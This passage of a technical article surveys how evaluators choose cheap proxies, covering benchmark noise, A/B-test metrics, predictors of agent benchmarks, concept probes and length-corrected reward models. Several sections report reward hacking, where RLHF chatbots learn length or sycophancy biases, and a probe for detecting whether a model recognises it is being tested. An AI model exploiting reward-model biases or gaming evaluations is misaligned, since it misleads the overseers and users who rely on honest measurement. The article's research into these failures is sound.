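Many benchmarks are averages of smaller tests, some noisier than others. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a new test one at a time, starting with the highest. With only 16 subjects, the new test had a higher ratio than the full MMLU and 2.6 points higher decision accuracy. On AutoBencher, a benchmark that a language model writes from Wikipedia articles, six subtasks were enough for a gain of 5 points. Heineman and colleagues appear to have chosen the subtasks and measured the gains with overlapping sets of models, so part of the improvement may be luck.

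A low ratio might also point to badly made questions, but the evidence for this is weak. An earlier review found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects. Ten of these subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance.

Adding questions is the more familiar way to reduce noise, but it has limits. AutoBencher has about 33,000 questions, more than any other benchmark in the study, but its scores varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions sampled from ARC Easy.

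Filtering changes what a benchmark measures. If an evaluator removes MMLU's law questions because they are noisy, the new score is steadier but no longer reflects knowledge of law. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later Ai2 model, handled this sensibly when it applied the ratio to its own benchmarks. It dropped BoolQ, on which models tended to switch between favouring "yes" and "no". It kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does, because no other benchmark in the set measured that ability, but left it out of the average so that its noise would not affect the overall score. It also returned to full test sets where it had used samples of 1,000 questions.

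A developer can reduce noise without dropping any questions by averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. If the variation is independent between checkpoints, averaging five of them cuts the standard deviation by more than half. On benchmark P in the example, it would fall from 0.4 to 0.18, and the chance of ordering two neighbours correctly would rise from 64% to 79%.

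The real gains were smaller. With bits per byte, averaging at both sizes raised decision accuracy on the combined score for all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Of the 20 single benchmarks in the main results, ten improved, five did not change and five got slightly worse, all by less than two points. Bits per byte had probably removed most of the noise already. Averaging was more consistently useful for stopping unpromising runs early, because at almost every stage of training, a running average of past scores predicted the final ranking better than the latest score did.

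### What a high ratio can hide

A high ratio does not show that a benchmark measures the right quality, and neither does agreement between benchmarks. For example, even the percentage of English words in a model's answers could have a high ratio.

A bias that all of a model's checkpoints share can also raise the signal-to-noise ratio. If one corpus contains the test's answers, the models trained on it will lead at every checkpoint and probably at every size. This contamination increases the signal but not the noise, so the benchmark looks better. Task familiarity can have the same effect, especially in the ratios for large models, where the signal is measured using other developers' models with very different training. Averaging checkpoints cannot remove a shared bias or the effect of a lucky starting point, because both last for the whole run.

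Another problem with bits per byte is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A model can give a high probability to the reference program for a coding task and still write a program that fails because of one wrong character. It can also write a working program that looks nothing like the reference. In addition, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text when bits per byte is calculated, whereas in use it has to continue from its own mistakes.

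Choosing the corpus with the fewest bits per byte can therefore favour text that merely resembles the reference answers. Magnusson and colleagues found a hint of this in their small models, where the total probability of all the answer options, including the wrong ones, was as good a basis for decisions as the probability of the correct answer. They suggest that this total may reflect how much text on the subject a model was trained on, which is useful to know about a corpus but differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

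The problem appears to be worse for models that reason at length. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such models from six families on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by how well they predicted ordinary web text gave an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36 with their accuracy, and ranking them by the probability they assigned to stronger models' worked solutions gave 0.33. A combination of other statistics, fitted to the models' results on other benchmarks, reached 0.81. These models differed in size, design and later training as well as in their corpora, so the comparison was harder than the one *DataDecide* was built for. Bits per byte is unlikely to work as well for choosing between finished models of this kind as it does for small models that differ only in their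 training text.

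## Choosing proxies by their past agreement with the target

A developer who has already trained some large models can check which small-model benchmark would have led her to the right training corpus. Other evaluators also collect past cases in which someone measured both the cheap proxy and the expensive target, then choose the proxy that would have worked best. Web companies choose metrics for their experiments this way, and AI researchers have used the method to replace costly tests of AI agents with cheap questions. Both assume that proxies that agreed with the target in the past will continue to do so.

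### Sampling error shared by proxy and target

Web companies test changes with randomised experiments, also called A/B tests. An online shop shows its current site to one random group of customers and a changed version to another. It estimates the change's effect on a metric as the difference between the groups' averages. The shop may care most about profit over several years, but it can't wait that long to decide, so it uses a faster metric such as the number of visits. To choose one, it looks through its past experiments for the metric on which the effects correlated best with the effects on profit.

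This correlation can be misleading because the same customers supply both measurements. Suppose keen shoppers make ten more visits and bring in $50 more profit than other customers. The shop tests four changes that have no effect, but by chance the two groups contain different shares of keen shoppers.

| Experiment | Extra keen shoppers in the group that saw the change | Measured effect on visits | Measured effect on profit |
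|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 percentage point | +0.1 | +$0.50 |
| 2 | −2 percentage points | −0.2 | −$1.00 |
| 3 | +2 percentage points | +0.2 | +$1.00 |
| 4 | −1 percentage point | −0.1 | −$0.50 |

The measured effects have a correlation of 1, although every true effect is zero. In real data, other random variation would weaken this correlation, but running more experiments of the same size would not remove it.

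Covariance, which is correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations, splits into two parts:

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

The usual argument for correcting the observed covariance between a proxy and its target is that correlated sampling errors can hide the covariance of the true effects. People who click more also tend to buy more, so the sampling errors in clicks and purchases are correlated. But a misleading headline can increase clicks and reduce purchases. If the true effects have a covariance of −0.5 and the errors have a covariance of 1.0, the observed covariance is 0.5, and clicks look like a good proxy. Subtracting the error covariance gives the right sign. Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking.com have developed ways to remove the error covariance, which improve estimates of the true covariance.

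### When the shared error helps

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that a better estimate of the covariance can produce a worse ranking of proxies. In the example below, A is the better proxy and shares more sampling error with the target. The last row assumes that the measured difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.4.

| | True covariance | Shared error | Observed | After exact correction |
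|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Proxy B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A's lead | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of ranking A first | | | 98% | 69% |

The correction reduces A's lead to a quarter of its original size but leaves the noise from having few experiments unchanged. The corrected ranking would therefore need 16 times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

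This depends on better proxies sharing more error with the target. Provenzano, of the online retailer Zalando, tested this on 262 experiments from one consumer platform, with 69 candidate proxies for short-term profit. To measure agreement without shared error, Provenzano randomly split each experiment's customers in two, then measured the experiment's effect on the candidate proxy in one half and its effect on profit in the other. Candidates that ranked higher on this agreement also tended to rank higher on shared error (Spearman correlation of 0.65).

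That figure is less certain than it would be with 69 independent candidates, because 55 of the candidates are averages of the 14 basic metrics. Among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

Provenzano then compared several ways of ranking the candidates, first in a simulation based on the archive and then on the real experiments. In the real test, each method ranked the candidates using half of the experiments. Provenzano then used the other half to calculate the average profit effect of the changes each candidate would have approved. A method's score was the correlation between its ranking and these averages.

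| Ranking method | Pairs in the right order (simulation) | Score on held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only for noise in the proxy | 85.4% | 0.286 |
| No correction | 81.7% | 0.249 |
| Shared error alone | 79.3% | 0.305 |
| Remove shared error, use the slope | 73.0% | 0.211 |
| Remove shared error, rescale by the proxy's spread | 64.3% | 0.124 |

The method that uses shared error alone did best on the real experiments, even though it ignores the effects of the changes and uses only how the metrics vary together among customers. None of the differences from the uncorrected method was statistically significant. The simulation and the real experiments ranked the methods in nearly the same order. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%, behind all but one of the corrections.

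Correction also becomes worthwhile with enough experiments, and how many depends on how well the company can measure the target. Reliability here is the share of the variation in measured effects on the target that comes from true effects. For the slope method with the shared error removed, the simulation gave these thresholds:

| Reliability of the target | Experiments needed to beat no correction |
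|---|---|
| 0.10 | More than 1,000 |
| 0.37 | Between 262 and 1,000 |
| 0.60 | Between 100 and 262 |
| 0.95 | Between 20 and 50 |

In a second version of the simulation, correction did better only at a reliability of 0.95, but the real archive's reliability was 0.104. A few experiments also dominated the correlations, so the archive's 262 experiments had an effective size of only about ten for a typical candidate. For an archive this small and noisy, Provenzano recommends little or no correction if shared error ranks the candidates well, and the mildest correction if it doesn't. If the effective size is in the hundreds, Provenzano recommends correcting in both cases.

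The result should not reassure a company whose changes often move clicks and purchases in opposite directions. Shared error would favour the wrong proxies in that case, and the company can check for this with Provenzano's split-customer test.

### Agreement on direction

A proxy can also correlate perfectly with the target and still lead a company to choose the wrong version of its site every time. Suppose three changes have effects of 1, 2 and 3 on profit, and −3, −2 and −1 on the proxy. The correlation is 1 because it depends only on how far each effect is from the average for its own metric. But a company that launches a change only when the proxy rises would reject all three, though each increases profit.

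Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, therefore combines correlation with two other criteria:

score = 0.6 × (r + 1) / 2 + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

Here r is the correlation between the effects on the proxy and the target, and D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments, such as light and heavy users, in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the target's overall effect.

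Amudala tested the score on nearly 14 million observations from an advertising trial by the company Criteo. The target was whether a person converted, for example by making a purchase.

| Proxy | r | D | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early_starts | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| early_watch | −0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| rebuffer_rate | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

In all 50 experiments, early_watch led to the right decision and rebuffer_rate led to the wrong one, even though rebuffer_rate looks better by correlation.

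The test is weak evidence of how well the score would work elsewhere. The 50 experiments are random slices of a single trial, so the true effect is the same in each and the differences between them should be almost entirely sampling error. The correlation r therefore mainly measures shared error, and 50 correct decisions amount to one decision repeated 50 times. In a second test, on 30 simulated experiments with data from a short-video platform, launching was right in 29 cases, so a rule that approved every change would have matched the best proxy's 97% accuracy.

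In both tests, choosing by Amudala's score gave the same proxy as choosing by correlation alone. The added criteria are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that they improve the choice.

Fragility was 68% for the best proxy on the video platform and 13% on Criteo. Amudala attributes the difference to users responding in more varied ways to recommendations than to advertising. But the video data covers only 7,176 users, compared with about 280,000 in each Criteo experiment, so some of the reversals may be due to noise. Amudala acknowledges that the method does not correct for such noise.

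### Matching the correction to the fault

The company can't tell from a single score what to do about a bad proxy, so *proxymate*, a software package from Meta, runs separate checks and pairs each fault with a correction.

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| The cases with a known target don't represent the population | Give under-represented cases more weight |
| The proxy is too high or too low by a steady amount | Subtract the average error |
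| The proxy's effects differ from the target's in a regular way across past experiments | Fit a line to the past effects and use it to predict the target |
| The relationship changes unpredictably between experiments | Widen the margin of error |
| The proxy cannot tell good cases from bad ones | Replace the proxy |

In the example with three changes, the line would correct the proxy, because adding 4 to each change's effect on the proxy gives its effect on profit.

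The order of the corrections matters. Meta wanted to estimate what share of accounts on a messaging service were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue with a higher share of suspicious accounts than the whole service. Scams made up 31.9% of the labelled sample, but the estimate fell to 3.0% after reweighting to match the whole service. Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data, but says it kept their relative sizes.

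One proxy put the figure at 13.9%. A standard method called prediction-powered inference adjusts such an estimate by the average difference between target and proxy among the labelled cases:

corrected estimate = proxy for everyone + (target − proxy, among labelled cases)

This gave 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%, because the labelled cases were unrepresentative. After reweighting, the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of the scams, and Meta rejected them all. The 3.0% estimate is also uncertain because it depends heavily on a small part of the sample.

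In another case, Meta wanted to know whether changes affected customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to become clear. A model's early predictions explained 82% of the variation in the eventual effects across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, but had the right sign in only 23 of the 27. Meta now uses the model to decide whether to launch a change and waits for the final outcome when it needs the exact size of the effect. Using the model for launch decisions seems reasonable if the four effects whose sign it got wrong were close to zero, since a wrong decision would then do little harm, but *proxymate* doesn't report their sizes.

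*proxymate* includes a proof that correcting a proxy with prediction-powered inference increases the average squared error when the proxy is already good enough.

### Predicting agent benchmarks from cheap questions

The same approach can reduce the cost of testing AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 once through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, costs about $600, or $1.20 per task. Most ordinary benchmark questions cost less than two cents each.

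Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, looked for 100 cheap questions that would predict a model's score on an agent benchmark. They had results for 14 models on 19 ordinary benchmarks, with 44,238 questions in total, and on four agent benchmarks. They chose a separate set of questions for each agent benchmark:

1. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on it and their scores on the agent benchmark. They ignored the sign, so a question that better agents usually get wrong can also qualify.
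2. They made one list of the questions with the strongest correlations.
3. They made a second list by multiplying each correlation by the question's leverage, a measure of how much it contributes to the main patterns in the models' scores on all the questions.
4. They fitted a regression to each list and took a weighted average of the two predictions.

To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regressions, and then predicted the omitted model's score. They fitted a separate formula to predict which of two models would do better.

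| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error, in points | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | Write tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
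| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the worst ranking, presumably because the models' scores on it are close together. A developer choosing between two strong coding models would be wrong about one time in five. The method is more useful for deciding which models to test in full.

Questions can predict a benchmark without resembling it. Of the 100 questions used to predict SWE-bench Verified, 65 involve images, although the benchmark is only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models well, while most of the models can already answer ordinary programming questions. The proxy may therefore measure general ability more than skill at fixing bugs. This is consistent with the finding that only 25 questions worked nearly as well, with an average error of 4.0 points.

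### Many candidates and few past cases

With enough candidates, some will match the target by luck. Suppose all 44,238 questions were useless and each was answered correctly by a random seven of the 13 models. There are 1,716 ways to choose seven models from 13, so about 26 questions would be answered correctly by exactly the seven best agents. About 26 more would be answered correctly by exactly the seven worst, and these would also qualify because the method ignores the sign. Luck alone could therefore fill about half of the 100 places with questions that seem to separate strong agents from weak ones perfectly.

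Song and colleagues show how serious this can be by comparing their method with Lasso and Ridge, two standard regressions that choose questions and fit the prediction in one step.

| Method | Average error on models used for fitting | Average error on models left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Ridge | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| PACE | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Lasso ranked the models it had seen almost perfectly (a Spearman correlation of 0.99), but the correlation fell to 0.46 on models left out. PACE overfits less because it scores each question separately. Song and colleagues chose PACE's questions again for each left-out model, without using that model, so its result on these models is good evidence that its choice of questions reflects more than luck.

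Held-out cases give a fair test only if they played no part in choosing the candidate proxies. Provenzano picked 20 of the 69 proxies from 2,497 combinations of metrics, partly because their observed correlation with profit was high across the whole archive, including the held-out experiments. Without those 20, the uncorrected method's score on held-out experiments fell from 0.249 to 0.191.

Using the same customers to make a decision and to measure its payoff inflates the result even more. It raised the score of Provenzano's uncorrected method from 0.249 to 0.562.

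There can also be too few past cases to show whether a relationship is stable. *proxymate* marks its comparison across experiments as unreliable when there are fewer than five experiments, and recommends extra care with margins of error when there are up to about 30. By that standard, 14 models are enough for a rough estimate, but not for much confidence in its precision.

### New systems and developers who train for the proxy

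Leaving out one model is an easier test than predicting a new kind of model. Eleven of the 14 models in *PACE* share a company with at least one other model in the set. When Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they could still learn from Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that errors may grow for models with a different design or training method, and recommend updating the set of models regularly. Leaving out all of a company's models would be a harder test, though not the same as predicting a model with a new design.

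Provenzano found a similar problem using experiments from two parts of the same platform. When the smaller part supplied the ranking and the larger part tested it, the uncorrected method moved ahead of the one that corrected only for shared error. This is a single comparison, so it is weak evidence, but a reason for caution.

The past cases also come from a time when nobody was trying to raise the proxy. Song and colleagues warn that if their 100 questions are fixed and public, a developer could train a model on them and get a high predicted score without making the model a better agent. She could raise the predicted score for SWE-bench Verified by training the model on visual puzzles. If the regression gives some questions negative weight, making the model fail them might even raise its predicted score.

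Leaving out past models cannot reveal this problem, because their developers had no reason to train for these questions. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the questions regularly, keeping them secret until the test, or drawing a new sample each time. Secrecy makes it harder to train on particular questions, but a developer who knows that visual puzzles count can still train on similar ones. (A later section covers models of how developers respond to a score.)

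An evaluator can also keep running the full agent benchmark on a few new models, chosen at random so that developers cannot predict which. If predicted scores rise faster than real ones, the proxy no longer predicts real scores as well as it did. At a few hundred dollars per run, this would cost little compared with choosing the wrong model.

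## Choosing concept probes that ignore a named nuisance

Researchers who study the inside of language models also choose proxies by how well they agree with known answers. A concept probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as whether a review is positive, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads a text. Most probes give each activation h a weight w and add up the results:

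score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b from labelled examples. The usual evidence for a probe is its decodability, meaning how well its score predicts the labels of new texts. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

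Suppose we train a sentiment probe on 100 product reviews, where most of the positive reviews are about books and most of the negative ones are about phones. The table gives the scores of three possible probes. The mixed probe adds 0.6 to the score when a review is about a book.

| Review | Number in training data | Sentiment only | Mixed | Category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, book | 45 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
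| Positive, phone | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Negative, book | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Negative, phone | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The category-only probe classifies 90 of the 100 reviews correctly without using sentiment. The mixed probe ranks every positive review above every negative one, so it has an AUROC of 1, as does the sentiment-only probe. You can't tell from the mixed probe's accuracy that it relies on the product category.

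Training can produce a probe that mixes sentiment with category even when sentiment alone would be enough. Common training methods find the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that if category correlates with sentiment among the hardest reviews, putting some weight on category widens the margin, so the probe will use it.

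### Edits that change only the nuisance

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein measured this reliance by editing texts so that only the nuisance changed.

| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation ("not", "never") | 834 of 1,427 |
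| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person ("I", "my") | 736 of 1,083 |

Crowd workers had already written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset, and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, made the others. In the biographies it swapped pronouns, first names and gendered nouns, and in the Amazon reviews it changed short phrases, such as "doesn't work" to "fails". Two judge models then compared each pair of texts, with no label showing which was the original. Klein kept an edit only if both models rated the concept unchanged and the text still fluent. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

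One of the judges was gpt-oss-120b itself, so the checks were not fully independent. On the restaurant reviews, which also have human labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits checked. The negation edits are less trustworthy. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted ones and rated 12% to 22% as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact.

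### The measures

Let T be 1 if the text has the concept and N be 1 if it has the nuisance. Klein compares decodability with three other measures:

leakage = average, over T = 0 and T = 1, of |AUROC of the score for N among texts with that T − 0.5|

conflict score = AUROC of the score for T among texts where T and N differ

nuisance sensitivity = average change in the score when an edit flips only N / average gap in score between texts with T = 1 and T = 0

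The change counts as positive when N moves to the value that went with T = 1 in training. The gap is measured on texts where T and N are uncorrelated. A sensitivity of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept does. Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, so a second version ignores their signs.

For the three probes in the example, the measures come out as follows.

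| Measure | Sentiment only | Mixed | Category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflict score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuisance sensitivity | 0 | 0.6 | Undefined |

The leakage measure compares only reviews with the same sentiment, because sentiment itself predicts the category in these data. The sentiment-only probe could identify the book reviews with an AUROC of 0.90. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect inference "imputation" and distinguishes it from what a score reveals beyond the concept.

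The conflict score doesn't penalize the mixed probe because the example has no noise. With real activations, the mixed probe would make more mistakes on the conflict cases, since it separates positive phone reviews from negative book reviews by only 0.4 instead of 1. The conflict score also doesn't penalize the opposite bias. A probe that gives phones 1 and books 0 gets a perfect score, although it is wrong about the other 90 reviews. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes a common alternative, worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. This measure would reveal that probe's errors.

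### Equally accurate probes

For each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary probes on activations from seven layers of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using several standard training methods. In the main experiment, T and N agreed in 90% of the training texts, as in the example. The table covers only the probes whose decodability was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Setting | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
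|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the worst of these cases, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between decodability and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

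In the two Amazon settings, the correlation in the training sample was evidently enough to make probes rely on the nuisance. In the original reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. But when the two were equally correlated with negative sentiment in the training samples, the typical probe was more sensitive to the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06).

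When T and N were uncorrelated in training, the average shift nearly disappeared in the biographies and the Amazon reviews, so an evaluator who can collect balanced training data should do that first. Balancing worked less well on the restaurant reviews, where some of the most accurate Qwen probes still had a sensitivity of up to 0.28. In those reviews, the activations for good food and good service point in similar directions, so a probe for one also partly responds to the other.

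### Four ways to choose a probe

If the training data are already correlated, the evaluator can still choose among the probes, using development data that she has set aside for this purpose. Klein compared four rules:

1. Take the probe with the highest decodability, which is standard practice.
2. Take the probe with the highest conflict score.
3. Take the probe with the lowest leakage among those within 0.01 of the best decodability.
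4. Add nuisance-erased probes to the candidates and take the highest conflict score.

To make a nuisance-erased probe for the product reviews, one would subtract the average activations of positive phone reviews from those of positive book reviews, and do the same for negative reviews. These differences show the directions in which the category moves the activations. One then removes those directions from every text's activations and trains the probe on what is left. (AlpacaEval's regression removes the effect of length after the judge has given its verdict, whereas erasure removes the nuisance before the probe sees the text.)

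The table gives each chosen probe's nuisance sensitivity on test data, with the change in decodability from the standard choice in brackets.

| Setting and model | Highest decodability | Highest conflict score | Lowest leakage | Conflict score, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.50 (−0.013) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Restaurant, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.27 (−0.004) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
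| Biographies, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.09 (−0.004) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Biographies, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.12 (−0.006) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
| Negation, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.07 (−0.007) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Negation, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.06 (−0.004) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
| First person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| First person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.08 (−0.007) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

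Combining erasure with the conflict score worked best. It cut sensitivity by about half or more in every row, with a loss of at most 0.007. Among ordinary probes, the conflict score helped wherever the standard choice was noticeably sensitive. In the negation setting, the standard choice was already almost insensitive, so there was little room to improve, and the leakage rule made things slightly worse.

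The losses may look larger than they are because Klein measured decodability on texts with the same correlation as the training data, where relying on the nuisance helps. A probe that ignores the nuisance should lose some accuracy on those texts, but it may do better on texts without the correlation.

The loss in decodability was larger in a fifth setting, where the concept was toxicity in online comments and the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. All of the most accurate probes had conflict scores below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Choosing by conflict score with erased probes lowered Qwen's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 but also lowered decodability by 0.034. Even when erased probes were available, the leakage rule chose a probe with a sensitivity of 0.31, presumably because the erased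 probes had lost too much accuracy to qualify. When activations came from only the last token instead of an average over the text, choosing an ordinary probe by conflict score lowered decodability by 0.156.

These results are in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits. Replacing one group with another often changes what a comment claims, for example when a comment says that a baker discriminated against a gay couple.

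### Labels for the nuisance

The standard rule requires labels only for the concept. Choosing by conflict score or leakage also requires nuisance labels for the development data, and erasure requires them for the training data too. None of the rules requires edited texts, which Klein used only to test the chosen probes. Labeling the nuisance takes fairly little work when a word list can find it, as with negation, and more when people have to label it by hand.

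Conflict cases, where concept and nuisance differ, can also be scarce. If the two agree 90% of the time, 1,000 development texts contain only about 100 conflict cases. Other researchers have tried to reduce the labelling. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tunes image and text classifiers using nuisance labels only on a small validation set. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) goes further and infers the groups from a trained model's errors, since texts that break the usual pattern are more common among its worst errors.

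Erasing a nuisance without using the concept's labels can damage the concept. He et al. studied chest X-rays in which having a chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. LEACE, a standard erasure method, makes the average activations equal for patients with and without a tube. This removed part of the signal for the diagnosis, yet the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Equalizing the averages within each diagnosis instead, much as Klein's erased probes do, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Both methods guarantee protection only against linear classifiers on the data used to fit them, so a more complex classifier might still detect the tube.

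### Nuisances nobody named

Klein does not treat passing these checks as proof that a probe measures the concept, because they cover only the nuisance the evaluator tested.

Suppose a fourth probe for the product reviews ignores the category but adds 0.6 whenever a review contains an exclamation mark. If exclamation marks are equally common in book and phone reviews, the probe has zero leakage for category, a perfect conflict score and a nuisance sensitivity of zero. Anyone could still raise a review's score by adding an exclamation mark.

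In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that a prompt's format can trigger a probe meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. The training data were benchmark questions and ordinary users' messages, matched for length so that the probe couldn't rely on length. But the benchmark questions had a distinctive format, such as multiple choice. When Devbunova had the users' messages rewritten in that format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect.

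Training on data in which format and purpose varied separately reduced the error to 7.2%. However, all the non-test prompts in those data, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of user messages, while the test prompts came from other collections. The improved probe may therefore have learned to detect a prompt's source, which would be another unnamed nuisance.

If a nuisance coincides with the concept completely, no selection rule can separate them, because there are no cases where the two conflict. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, each represented by a single dataset, and got 100% accuracy. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they compared only the two datasets with four answer options, but fell to chance when they removed dataset identity, number of options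 and answer length. They conclude that the probes detected only the task's format. But because each kind of reasoning had its own dataset, removing dataset identity necessarily removed any real difference in reasoning too.

Correcting for one nuisance can even increase reliance on another, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found in image classifiers. (The next section describes a similar shift in reward models.)

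In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) look for probes' reliance on features that nobody has named. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses from an image model's activations and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as containing them. They then trained a second probe on those pictures, labelled as if they contained horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, although their training data contained no examples of it. The misclassified pictures may share some real features of horses, such as four legs, so the result does not show exactly how much of the accuracy comes from nuisances. But an evaluator can search these pictures for nuisances to test next.

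## Reward models corrected for length and the biases that replace it

A reward model is a language model that scores another model's answers, and developers use it in place of human judges during training. To build one, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then train the reward model to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses, but with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model.

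The chatbot under development then writes many answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

This training reinforces overrated answers as readily as good ones. Suppose a chatbot writes three answers with a true quality of 6, 5 and 4, and the reward model overrates the last by 3 points because it is long. The scores are then 6, 5 and 7, so training favours the worst answer. Over thousands of prompts, the chatbot learns to write long answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that real reward models bring.

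### Correcting for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, for example 0.001 points. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the bias from data. They use a regression on a large set of scored answers to find the typical score at each length, then subtract it from each answer's score. This assumes that true quality is, on average, the same at every length.

The correction raised the results of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Chatbots trained with the corrected scores also had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. But neither test measures whether some other bias grew.

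Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that another bias can easily replace the length bias, because a chatbot that can no longer raise its score with length may raise it in another way. As a precedent, they cite a similar shift that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2023.

### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues start from a list of measurable features, such as an answer's length, its stated confidence and its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A feature is spurious if, for a given prompt and given values of the other features, true quality does not depend on it. The reward model's reliance on a feature is the feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the score on the whole list, fitted to a fixed collection of answers called the audit data. A correction for one bias reduces the size of one coefficient. In its standard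 form, it removes the coefficient completely:

corrected score = score − reliance on length × length

To classify the result, they compare a chatbot trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score.

| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
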